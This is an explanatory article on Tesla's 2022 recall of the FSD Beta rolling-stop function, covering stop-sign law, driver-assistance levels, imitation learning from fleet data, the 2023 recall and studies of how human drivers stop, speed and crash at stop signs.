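# Learned imitation of bad driving habits and Tesla's 2022 rolling-stop recall

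## Stop signs, driver-assistance software and learning from drivers

In early 2022, Tesla recalled a piece of driver-assistance software because it let cars drive slowly through some stop signs without stopping. Many people drive that way every day, but the recall removed the behavior from the cars.

Several developers, including Tesla, now train driving software on recordings of people driving, and the software can learn drivers' bad habits along with their good ones. The rolling-stop function that Tesla recalled also reproduced a human habit, but engineers had written it as a rule, which is an older method.

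### What the law requires at a stop sign

An all-way stop is an intersection where every approach has a stop sign. In the United States, the states write the traffic rules. Section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires a driver at a stop sign to stop at the limit line, which is the line painted across the lane. If there is no limit line, the driver must stop before the near crosswalk. If there is no crosswalk either, the driver must stop at the entrance to the intersecting road. The section contains no exception for an empty intersection.

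State law also defines what counts as stopping. New York's Vehicle & Traffic Law, under *Stop* (2014), defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement", and the Revised Code of Washington, under *Stop* (2024), uses the same words. This is a full stop, in which the vehicle's speed reaches zero. In a rolling stop, the driver passes the sign at low speed without the wheels coming to rest. A driver who slows to walking pace, looks both ways, even carefully, and carries on has made a rolling stop.

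At intersections where only some approaches have stop signs, California's *Vehicle Code section 21802* requires a driver who has stopped to give way to vehicles on the other road that have already entered the intersection or are dangerously close. The section does not apply to all-way stops. There, according to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, drivers stop and then go in order of arrival, and when two arrive together, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right.

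### Level 2 driver assistance and the names of FSD

Tesla sells its driver-assistance software in the United States as "Full Self-Driving", or FSD. It steers, brakes, accelerates, changes lanes and handles intersections, but it is a Level 2 system on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a Level 1 system as one that helps continuously with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system helps with both, and the driver remains "fully responsible" for driving. Level 3 is the first level at which the system handles the whole task, with a person ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within a limited area.

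A system's SAE level describes who is responsible for the driving and indicates little about the system's skill. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence that the company prepared for European approval of FSD, cites SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, to explain that a level reflects how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between driver and system. Software that can cross a busy city therefore stays at Level 2 as long as its design requires a person to watch the road and intervene.

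Tesla tells its customers the same thing in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual: "You are driving Model S at all times". The chapter also makes the driver responsible for deciding whether to stop or continue at an intersection, and warns against relying on the software for that decision. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores repeated warnings and does not resume steering, the car slows to a stop. The driver can take over at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a button, which is called a disengagement.

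The product has changed its name several times. At the time of the recall it was FSD Beta, and it was still "beta" in January 2024, when CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) complained that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised otherwise. It later became Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is still the American name. In China, Tesla had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" by May 2026, a name that Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026) called more truthful. Tesla's European websites followed in the autumn, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, had become the first in Europe to approve FSD, in a more restrictive version than the American one. It declared that a vehicle with FSD "is not self-driving". FSD here refers to the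 product under all these names.

### Written rules and learned driving

All driving software needs a function, called the policy, that uses what the car senses to set how much it steers, brakes or accelerates. Developers have two basic ways of making a policy.

One way to program a car's driving behaviour is with hand-written rules, which engineers specify explicitly in code. For a stop sign, the code might tell the car to brake to zero speed at the line, wait until the intersection is clear, and go when its turn comes. These programs usually have separate modules for working out what is around the car, planning a path and operating the controls. Fortune (2025) described Tesla's original approach this way. An engineer can open such a program, find the stop-sign rule and read the speed at which the car may enter the intersection, such as 5 mph, because someone typed in that number or a formula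 that yields it.

The other way is imitation learning, which trains a policy to output what human drivers did in the same situation. The developer collects recordings that pair each scene with the driver's response. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, receives the scene and produces an action. Training changes the numbers a little at a time so that the network's actions move closer to the drivers'. Nobody has to write down what a stop sign means, because the network's behaviour at stop signs comes from what people did at them in the recordings. That behaviour is spread over all the numbers, so an engineer can't find it in a line of code.

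An end-to-end system takes this furthest, using one trained network to turn camera images into driving commands with few or no hand-written driving rules in between. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, described the company's version in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The network takes in raw video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Half a minute of input can amount to two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must reduce to about two. Engineers can also have the network output traffic signs or road edges to help them find faults, but only the control commands move the car.

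Elluswamy explained the change by saying that people's driving preferences are hard to put into code. The example in the talk was a large puddle on a two-way road. Drivers normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but most would cross into it to avoid the puddle if they had a clear view and there was no traffic. An engineer writing rules has to decide how heavily to penalize driving through the puddle and driving on the wrong side of the road, and then do the same for every other such choice, whereas a network can learn these trade-offs from examples.

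"End-to-end" refers to how much of the driving task a single network handles, whereas "imitation learning" means training it on examples of human driving. The same network can also learn by trial and error in a simulator, which Elluswamy mentioned as a use for Tesla's own simulator.

### Fleet data

The recordings come largely from customers' cars, which send video and driving records, known as fleet data, back to the manufacturer. Tesla has gathered this data for years. In 2017, Electrek reported that the company was asking owners to share short clips from the outside cameras so that its software could learn to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. In an end-to-end system, the software also learns how to drive from such clips.

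Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car processes camera data on board by default, and the company needs the owner's consent before it can receive recordings for fleet learning. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, the clips are several megabytes each, and Tesla collects them only in certain scenarios.

Even so, there is far more driving than Tesla can use. Elluswamy put the fleet's output at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, a figure quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and said in the talk that the company could never store it all. Most of it is uneventful highway travel. Tesla therefore picks out clips with triggers, which may be explicit conditions or small networks that each detect one type of scene. Another method keeps the cases where the model's prediction differed from what happened. Some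 of the clips Elluswamy showed came from manual driving, so a person can contribute to the training without ever switching FSD on.

### Tesla's change to an end-to-end system

Tesla made the move with version 12 of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes Musk's live broadcast of the software from a moving car in August 2023. Musk said version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or stopping at stop signs.

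Customers began to receive version 12 in January 2024. On city streets only, it replaced the old code with one network "trained on millions of video clips", according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. The change reached highway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The rolling-stop recall came about two years before version 12, when programmers still wrote the code that controlled the car.

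### Recalls and over-the-air updates

In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the states regulate human drivers and most other aspects of vehicle operation. Rolling past a stop sign breaks state traffic law, and when a car's software does it, NHTSA can also examine whether the product is safe.

NHTSA sets minimum safety standards, and carmakers test their own vehicles and certify that they comply. The agency's main power over cars already on the road is the recall. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's booklet for owners, a vehicle can be recalled if it fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Such a defect is generally a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Most of the booklet's examples are parts that break or malfunction, such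 as wheels that crack and accelerators that stick. But the legal definition of vehicle safety it quotes also covers accidents caused by a vehicle's design or performance, so a part can work as intended and still be defective.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, before NHTSA becomes involved. In other cases the agency investigates, often after complaints from owners, and asks for a recall. It can also order one, and the manufacturer can contest the order in court. In every case, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the problem for free.

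That fix may be an over-the-air update, which is new software that the carmaker sends to the car wirelessly, so the owner does not have to visit a workshop. Musk called the word "recall" "outdated & inaccurate" for such updates in a remark about a different Tesla recall, which InsideEVs reported in *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. NHTSA holds that software repairs count as recalls.

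Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, agrees with the agency. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024), Smith explains that a software update is a recall if the carmaker makes it to fix a safety problem, but not if it improves a system that was already reasonably safe. Companies and regulators often disagree about which kind of update a carmaker has made. Smith would keep the legal term and distinguish "physical" from "virtual" recalls. A virtual recall is almost no trouble for the owner and reaches nearly every car, but the ease of the repair is not a measure of how serious the fault was.

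Manufacturers must notify owners of a recall by first-class mail even if the software update has already arrived, as Bloomberg Law points out. In its rolling-stop letter, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told owners about a safety defect it had already removed and asked them to check their software version.

### Three routes for a human habit

A habit such as the rolling stop can get into a car's software as a written rule, learned behaviour or a user setting.

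Engineers can deliberately write a rule that lets the car do what drivers do. The function that Tesla recalled was a rule of this kind. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes it as a speed ceiling with a list of conditions, and Tesla could disable it as a distinct function. A network trained to match recorded drivers can also learn to roll past stop signs if those drivers do, even though nobody at the company chose that behaviour. There is then no separate function to turn off, so engineers have to change the data or the training, or put some check around the network.

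A user setting lets the driver choose how cautious or aggressive the software is, usually through a driving profile. InsideEVs reported that version 10.3 of FSD Beta offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles, and that the last two permitted rolling stops. The profiles in the current owner's manual range from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max. A speed offset is a narrower setting that lets the software exceed the limit by a percentage the driver picks.

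The routes can combine. The recalled function worked only if the owner's profile settings enabled it, so a menu choice switched on a rule that engineers had written. A profile can also adjust the behaviour of a learned system. A car that rolls past the sign looks the same to a bystander in every case.

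## The 2022 recall of Tesla's rolling-stop function

From October 2020 until early 2022, FSD Beta included a function that let a car roll through an all-way stop when the intersection seemed empty. The fullest description is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA to declare the function a defect.

### From release to recall

Tesla introduced the function on October 20, 2020, in firmware release 2020.40.4.10, which it sent over the air to the small group of owners then testing FSD Beta. It attracted little notice for more than a year. In October 2021 it appeared in the on-screen descriptions of Tesla's new driving profiles. Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) traced the wider attention to an article in The Verge on January 9, 2022. Twitter users began alerting NHTSA, and Insurance Journal reported that social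 media attention led the agency to question Tesla.

Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and January 19 to discuss the function and its operating limits. Between the meetings, Streetsblog wrote that a recall was unlikely any time soon. On January 20, Tesla decided to issue a recall, and it filed the report on January 27.

The recall covered 53,822 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars with FSD Beta in the United States, and Tesla extended it to Canada. Some of the cars dated from 2016, four years before the function existed, and had received it by download. Firmware 2021.44.30.15, which Tesla planned to send out from early February, disabled the function, and Tesla said later releases would leave it off. The release notes for FSD Beta 10.10, published by Teslarati, listed the change as "Disabled rolling-stop functionality in all FSD Profiles". Tesla also issued a one-page service bulletin to its workshops,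 *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full Self-Driving (Beta)* (2022), which told technicians to check the version number and update the car if necessary.

Some press reports dated the release a year too late. The Next Web wrote "last October", and Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, gave October 2021. Tesla's chronology gives 2020, and the version number begins with that year. The mistake probably arose because the profiles arrived in October 2021, as InsideEVs reported. Insurance Journal also gave the date as "Oct. 20" without a year.

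Most owners had the function for less time than the correct date suggests. FSD Beta ran on only a few thousand American cars at the end of September 2021 and on nearly 60,000 by late January 2022, according to figures from Tesla in the same story, so most of the recalled cars had had the function for about four months at most.

### The seven conditions

The car made a rolling stop only if seven conditions were all met. Otherwise, it was supposed to stop fully. Tesla listed the conditions without giving reasons, but their purposes are fairly easy to infer.

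The function worked only if the owner had enabled it in the FSD Beta profile settings. The software only had to look up this setting, and the car would not roll through stop signs for someone who had never chosen a profile that allowed it. Tesla did not explain how owners enabled the function during the year before the profiles existed.

The car also had to be approaching an all-way stop. Where only some approaches have stop signs, traffic on the other road may arrive at full speed. The software therefore had to identify the type of intersection, which is not always obvious from the car because the signs on the other approaches face other drivers. Stumpf pointed out that the conditions assume the car identifies an all-way stop correctly.

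The car had to be traveling below 5.6 mph, about the pace of a slow jog. A car can measure its own speed without cameras, so this condition hardly depended on perception. The low speed also limited how far the car would travel before it could stop for something unexpected. Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, put the stopping distance at that speed at 1.1 feet in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (brad, 2022). This is about right for hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out the software's or driver's reaction time. A delay of half a second adds about four feet.

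Another condition was that the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection. This was presumably to prevent collisions and to keep the car from taking another driver's turn. Tesla did not define "relevant". The software had to detect other cars and judge which ones mattered. Taken literally, the condition did not cover a car already stopped at its own stop line, even if that driver had arrived first and had the right to go.

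A separate condition required that the software detect no relevant pedestrians or bicyclists, whether moving or standing still. This condition depended heavily on perception, since a person is smaller than a car and easier to miss. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog that a car cannot see every vulnerable road user, such as someone who "pops out from behind the bush".

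The requirement of sufficient visibility partly addressed that problem. If a hedge or a parked van blocks the view, detecting nobody is weak evidence that nobody is there. The software therefore had to estimate how much of the intersection it could see, and Tesla did not state how much was enough.

Finally, every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Slower traffic leaves more time to react, although a car at 30 mph still covers 44 feet in a second. The software needed the speed limit of the crossing road as well as the Tesla's own road, either from signs or from a map. Even if it had the right limit, drivers on the crossing road could be exceeding it.

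The car could check only two of the seven conditions, the profile setting and its own speed, without information about its surroundings. The other five depended on accurate camera or map data. Because all seven had to hold for the car to roll through a stop, many errors were harmless. If the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, for example, the car made a full stop. But if it missed a real pedestrian, the car could roll on as though the intersection were empty. Tesla listed no warning that would have alerted the driver.

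### A rule that engineers wrote

In the recall report, Tesla described the function as "designed to allow the vehicle to travel" through an all-way stop without coming to a complete stop. Engineers had written this common human habit into the software as a rule.

The details fit that description. The function arrived in one identifiable release, worked under a fixed list of conditions and had a maximum speed of 5.6 mph. That is almost exactly 2.5 meters per second, a round number that an engineer might well have chosen. Tesla could also switch the function off for every profile in a single update. A habit that a network had learned from recordings would be unlikely to be so clearly defined.

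Hand-written rules also governed the rest of Tesla's driving software at the time. A biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), gives examples from Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, such as rules to stop at a red light or stay out of oncoming traffic.

Customers' recordings may have helped train the part of the software that recognized stop signs and pedestrians, but recognizing a stop sign is a separate task from deciding to roll past it. The recall report and Tesla's letter to owners, support page and service bulletin don't mention customer data as a source of that decision, and neither does NHTSA's letter about the recall. Engineers might have looked at how owners drove before settling on 5.6 mph, but those documents contain no evidence of this. Even if they did, a person would still have chosen the number and written the rule.

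Tesla's programming "intentionally allowed" rolling stops, as Stumpf reported, but some coverage suggested that the cars had learned the habit. Collision Repair Magazine's *Full Stop* opened by saying that Tesla's AI "appears to be picking up some bad human habits", although it later called the function deliberate.

### How software can work as intended and still be defective

The rolling stop did not have to malfunction to count as a defect, because a defect can lie in a car's design. NHTSA (2016) issued a nonbinding enforcement bulletin on how it applies defect law to automated driving. The agency treats software, including updates sent after the sale, as motor vehicle equipment, so a software flaw can count as a defect in the car.

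NHTSA often identifies a defect from a record of failures. But according to the bulletin, when the agency already knows the engineering cause of a hazard, a software defect exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". The cause of the rolling stop was clear, because Tesla could describe exactly when the car would fail to stop.

The other part of the test, an unreasonable risk to safety, concerns future harm. It generally requires a likelihood of more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths, but a very small number can suffice if the hazard is serious enough. The bulletin cites a case about General Motors carburetors that could cause engine fires, in which the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries too many.

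The driver's duty to supervise FSD does not necessarily make rolling stops safe either. In the bulletin, NHTSA warned that a design may be unreasonably risky if it fails to allow for foreseeable distraction or error. A distracted driver might not brake for a pedestrian the car had not detected.

NHTSA explained the reason for the recall in a letter to Tesla dated January 31, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), writing that failing to stop "can increase the risk of a crash". It did not estimate how many crashes the function might cause. According to Insurance Journal, the agency told reporters that the federal ban on selling cars with dangerous defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe".

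Templeton thought this a new and unwelcome use of the agency's power. He argued that NHTSA had never stopped a company from selling a car because it could go 100 mph, or because its cruise control could be set that high. An ordinary car will drive straight through a stop sign if the driver does not brake, while Tesla's car at least slowed down. Templeton accepted that the question of authority was unsettled. However, a driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph chooses that speed, while a driver using the rolling-stop function chose a profile and let the software control whether the car stopped at each intersection.

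Koopman told Streetsblog that NHTSA cannot enforce the states' stop-sign laws but can find a car's design unsafe because it breaks many state laws. Because Tesla declared the defect itself, no court had to decide whether that reasoning was enough in this case.

### Musk's defense

Musk replied on Twitter on February 1 that "there were no safety issues". He said, as quoted by The Next Web, that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. The pro-Tesla account Whole Mars Catalog had also defended the behavior, writing that it was "by design! not a mistake" and made the ride more comfortable, but NHTSA's case did not depend on whether the behavior was a mistake.

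Musk's summary matches several of the seven conditions. His figure of 2 mph may have been typical, but according to the recall report, the software allowed speeds up to 5.6 mph. He also did not mention that the car might wrongly classify its view as clear.

Tesla's safety record gave Musk some support. As of January 27, 2022, Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths, warranty claims or field reports related to the function. But most of the cars had had the function for only a few months. Tesla also published no count of how many rolling stops they had made, so nobody outside the company can tell how low a crash rate the record implies.

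Tesla's formal position also differed from that of Musk, its chief executive, who was publicly denying that there was a safety defect. In its letter to owners, Tesla stated that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". The wording is partly a formality, since Tesla used the same sentence a year later in its letter about a recall whose basis it disputed, but it was still a legal declaration of a safety defect.

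### What "voluntary" meant

Tesla wrote that it had "voluntarily" decided on the recall, which it described on its support page as "proactively issued". The Next Web doubted that the company had any other option, and Templeton wrote that the agency was forcing Tesla to act.

A recall counts as voluntary when the manufacturer declares the defect without an order from NHTSA, but the company may still be under pressure. A carmaker that knows of a safety defect must report it or risk civil penalties. NHTSA told Fierce Electronics by email that it held regular discussions with all manufacturers and would "act immediately" if information showed a possible safety risk. The rolling-stop function had been in place for fifteen months when Tesla decided to recall it, the day after its second meeting with the agency.

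Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022* (2022), a database entry based on NHTSA's records, lists the manufacturer as the initiator of the recall, and the public record does not show that NHTSA asked for it. Tesla has not explained its decision, but it seems most likely that the company withdrew the function after the agency's questions made an investigation or an order look possible.

### The February 2023 recall

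On February 15, 2023, Tesla issued another recall that involved incomplete stops. It covered all 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it. This time NHTSA requested the recall. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the agency did so on January 25, when it raised concerns about four kinds of driving. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla still called the recall voluntary, although Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2019* (2023) lists NHTSA's defects office as the initiator.

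*Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported that NHTSA found the problems in its own tests during a wider investigation. The agency attributed the risk to "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". The recall covered stop signs, yellow lights, changes in speed limits and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla had identified 18 warranty claims that might be related, but knew of no injuries or deaths.

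Tesla and NHTSA described the stop-sign problem differently. According to NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), the car could enter an intersection "without coming to a complete stop". Tesla referred to the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when the intersection was clear, which suggests that the car did stop, but so briefly that people might not notice. Neither document gives the speeds that NHTSA measured, so we can't tell from them which description was more accurate.

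Cars that had missed the 2022 update are unlikely to explain the new finding. A recall database's entry for the earlier campaign, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), gives a completion rate of 100 percent. There is also no sign that Tesla had switched the old function back on. In interviews with Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one owner complained that the car now "always has to stop at stop signs", which felt less natural. Another had begun to use FSD Beta less because the car waited so long at empty intersections. However, these are drivers' impressions, and a person in the car would notice a long wait more easily than the difference between zero and half a mile per hour.

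The first remedy therefore seems to have kept the rolling-stop rule off. But the 2022 recall dealt only with a rule that let cars roll through all-way stops, while the later finding concerned stop-sign intersections more generally. A car can fail to stop fully without any rule that permits it, for example if the software releases the brakes a moment too early. The problem in the later finding also arose before Tesla changed to an end-to-end system.

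Tesla's second remedy was vaguer than its first, which disabled a named function in 2022. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* lists the stop-sign item as an adjustment to how the car slowed down, intended to make the maneuver "feel more perceptible and natural". Tesla did not promise in the notes that the car would stop completely at every stop sign.

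## How people drive at stop signs and speed limits

Most American drivers do not fully stop at a stop sign unless other traffic forces them to. Training data recorded from ordinary driving therefore contains more rolling stops than full ones. The proportion depends on the intersection, the traffic and what the observer counts as a stop.

### Counts of full and rolling stops

For *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), Feest watched three stop signs in Berkeley, California, from a parked car in early 1967. Feest used the categories in a police training brochure, which counted even a momentary halt as a full stop. To find out who would stop for the sign alone, Feest excluded drivers who had waited for crossing cars, and only 14 percent of the rest stopped fully. In a smaller group that met cross traffic, 78 percent stopped fully.

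Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, later put cameras and recorders in the personal cars of 32 Omaha-area drivers for four weeks. The drivers were not a cross-section of the public, because the study was about diabetes and 18 of them had it. The team counted a stop as full only if it lasted at least two seconds, which is longer than the law requires. Traffic again made a large difference. Drivers stopped fully in 85 percent of passes when a crossing vehicle affected their driving, but in only 20 percent when there was no crossing vehicle.

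Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues (2023), in *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, studied 68 Omaha drivers aged 65 to 90. They counted a full stop whenever a driver's speed fell to approximately zero, however briefly, and they included times when other traffic was at the intersection. Both choices tend to raise the share of full stops.

The largest set of recordings is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024), which covers rural intersections in six states. InTrans, the institute that did the research, dates the recordings to 2011 to 2014 in *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022). In 34 percent of 3,959 passes through 46 all-way stops, drivers never slowed below about 5 mph. For a separate comparison between ordinary driving and crashes, the researchers sorted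 111 ordinary passes into full, rolling and non-stops.

| Source | Passes counted | Full stop means | Full | Rolling | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feest | 391 in Berkeley, without cross traffic | Wheels cease to move, even briefly | 14% | 62% at 2–10 mph, 21% at 10–20 mph | 4% |
| Barnwal and colleagues | 1,660 in Nebraska and Iowa, unaffected by traffic | At least 2 seconds | 21% | 62% | 17% |
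| Basulto-Elias and colleagues | 2,596 in Omaha, older drivers, any traffic | About 0 mph | 37% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Federal Highway Administration | 111 at rural intersections, any traffic | About 0 mph | 25% | 44% | 32% |

The last two columns are hard to compare because the sources define the categories differently. A car that passes the sign at 7 mph makes a rolling stop under Feest's categories but no stop under the Federal Highway Administration's, which put the boundary at about 5 mph. Barnwal and colleagues used "no stop" only for drivers who did not slow down at all. Tesla's recalled function had a ceiling of 5.6 mph, so it could pass a sign at a speed above or below the 5 mph boundary. This was not unusually fast compared with human drivers, whose lowest speed at the rural all-way stops averaged about 4 mph.

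NBC Connecticut filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections for *Reckless on our Roads*. Roughly 24 percent stopped fully, 71 percent made rolling stops and 5.5 percent did not stop.

Factors other than traffic also affect whether drivers stop. Feest found that 21 percent of drivers with passengers stopped fully, compared with 10 percent of those driving alone. Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* reports Andrew Gilbey's finding that drivers in New Zealand copied a car ahead that failed to stop but were unaffected by one that stopped. Drivers turning right at the rural all-way stops were the most likely to keep going, especially where there was no painted stop line.

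In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Stop Lines*, Duhn, Dirks and colleagues (2020) filmed 16 Minnesota intersections before and after workers painted a stop line, and found no significant change in whether drivers stopped. Speed limits and the driver's view of the crossing road mattered more. The team rechecked its video because the first count of drivers ignoring the sign looked suspiciously high, which suggests that sorting slow passes by eye can be uncertain.

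### Tesla's figure of 0.5 percent

During Musk's demonstration drive in August 2023, Elluswamy cited data Tesla had analyzed and said that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. Kothari, who reported the remark, does not give the sample size, define a stop, or say whether the figure includes drivers who had to wait for other traffic.

If it does, the figure is far too low for the places researchers have studied. In the full set of 3,004 passes that Barnwal and colleagues reviewed, 23 percent (681) were full stops made when a crossing vehicle affected the driver, and that share doesn't include any other full stops.

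The figure is more plausible if Tesla counted only drivers with a clear road, but most published rates of complete stops are still much higher. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a review on an Arizona bicycle-law website, lists several rates for drivers who were not forced to stop by traffic, including 24.1 percent in a 1986 Canadian study that required a two-second halt and 4.6 percent in a 2007 study. The review also cites a 1997 count at all-way stops in Gwinnett County, Georgia, in which 7.4 percent of drivers stopped completely. Every percentage in that count corresponds to a whole number of cars out of 27, so it may have covered as few as 27 cars.

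John Trinkaus's repeated roadside counts came closest to Tesla's figure. His final paper, in 1997, reported that full stops had fallen from about 37 percent to 1 percent in 17 years. Chicago magazine gives the last figure as 3 percent, but *Stop Sign Compliance* quotes 1 percent from the paper itself. All four intersections were residential T-junctions with signs meant to discourage speeding and through traffic. The signs lacked the usual engineering justification, and drivers tend to disregard such signs. The counts are good evidence of a decline at those intersections, but later studies in Nebraska and Connecticut found full-stop rates well above 1 percent.

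A stricter definition of a full stop could account for some of the gap. A person at the roadside will probably record a car creeping at half a mile per hour as stopped, and "approximately zero" in the instrumented studies may include it too. A car's own speed record can be more exact. If Tesla required a reading of exactly zero, some of the full stops in the other studies would count as rolling stops under its definition. Requiring the car to stay stopped for a minimum time would reclassify more of them.

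Measured compliance also depends on where the car stops. Many drivers go past the limit line to get a better view. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, records a complete stop on the line or crosswalk as only partial compliance. At one of the Minnesota intersections, where the line was unusually far back, over 80 percent of the drivers who stopped did so between the line and the edge of the crossing road. If a count included only cars that reached exactly zero speed behind the line with no other traffic present, the total could be very small.

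Tesla's sample may also have been unrepresentative, since the company keeps only selected clips. Without the analysis, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The published studies support a weaker claim, that roughly one driver in five or fewer stops fully when the road is clear, and the rate varies widely between intersections. Even at that rate, a network's training data would contain many more examples of rolling than of stopping at empty intersections. None of these studies specifically sampled Tesla owners, who may drive differently.

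### Speeding

Drivers exceed speed limits at least as readily. The Federal Highway Administration found that drivers approaching the rural all-way stops exceeded the limit in 81 percent of passes, by more than 5 mph in 40 percent and by more than 10 mph in 20 percent.

These figures use the highest speed a car reached in the last 600 meters before the sign, so a driver who was over the limit for a second counts the same as one who sped the whole way. The roads were rural, with an average limit of about 42 mph, and the results may not hold for city streets, motorways or European roads. Surveys can produce even higher figures because they ask about habits over a long time. *Stop Sign Compliance* quotes a 2018 article on a survey that included questions about speeding, in which 99.97 percent of drivers gave answers indicating that they had broken some traffic law.

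The same drivers often speed and roll through stop signs. In InTrans data, drivers who approached an all-way stop at least 10 mph over the limit had about 1.85 times the odds of passing the sign without slowing below 5 mph. A developer who removes the fastest drivers from a set of recordings would therefore probably remove some of the worst stop-sign behavior too.

Driving faster makes a crash harder to avoid and more severe. A car's kinetic energy and braking distance both rise with the square of its speed. Suppose a child is standing about 86 feet ahead, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A car going 30 mph stops just short of the child. A car going 35 mph hits the child at about 22 mph, and a car going 40 mph hits the child at about 32 mph.

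Drivers sometimes defend speeding as keeping up with traffic, and they have a point, because a car going faster or slower than the cars around it encounters more of them. If traffic moves at 40 mph with 20 cars to the mile, about 200 cars an hour will come up behind someone driving at 30 mph in the same direction, and each will have to slow down or overtake. A driver who matches the traffic avoids most of these encounters. But at the higher speed, the car still needs more distance to stop, and hits harder, if a pedestrian steps out or the traffic ahead stops suddenly.

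### Crashes at stop signs

Police in the United States report nearly 700,000 crashes at stop signs each year, and about a third involve injuries. Retting, Weinstein and Solomon (2004) give this estimate in *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities*. They examined police reports from 1996 to 2000 and found that stop-sign violations accounted for about 70 percent of the crashes they studied.

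The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, summarized what appears to be the same research and reported that about two-thirds of the crashes involved drivers who said they had stopped first. That figure and the 70 percent figure can both be right if a "violation" includes stopping and then failing to give way, so the 70 percent may include drivers who did stop. Drivers who have just crashed have a reason to claim they stopped, so the true share who stopped is probably lower than two-thirds.

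Drivers who failed to stop were involved in a relatively small share of the crashes, according to the Institute, but those crashes caused more serious injuries. The study excluded four-way stops, so its results apply mainly to intersections where traffic on the other road has no stop sign. Tesla's function was not supposed to roll through those intersections.

Research on rural roads also suggests that misjudgment causes more crashes than failure to stop. The Federal Highway Administration cites Minnesota studies of right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another. At rural intersections with a stop sign on the minor road, 56 percent of these crashes happened because a driver chose too small a gap in traffic, and 25 percent because a driver failed to stop. A 2000 report by Stokes and colleagues, quoted in *Stop Sign Compliance*, concluded that most crashes at rural two-way stops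 involved drivers who did not see an approaching car or misjudged its speed.

A full stop does not prevent that mistake, but it gives the driver longer to look and, as Basulto-Elias and colleagues point out, makes the driver's intention clearer to other people. They also found that drivers who looked around more were more likely to stop. Among drivers without cognitive impairment, the estimated chance of a full stop was 23 percent for those who looked repeatedly to the left or right and 5 percent for the others. If drivers who stop have fewer crashes, some of the difference may come from their looking more carefully.

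There is very little direct evidence on the risk of slow rolling stops. Federal Highway Administration researchers compared 19 crashes, near-crashes and similar events at stop signs with 111 ordinary passes. Drivers failed to slow below 5 mph in 42 percent of the events and 32 percent of the ordinary passes. The odds of failing to slow were 1.65 times as high in the events, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 4.47, so the data are compatible with a large increase in risk or with none.

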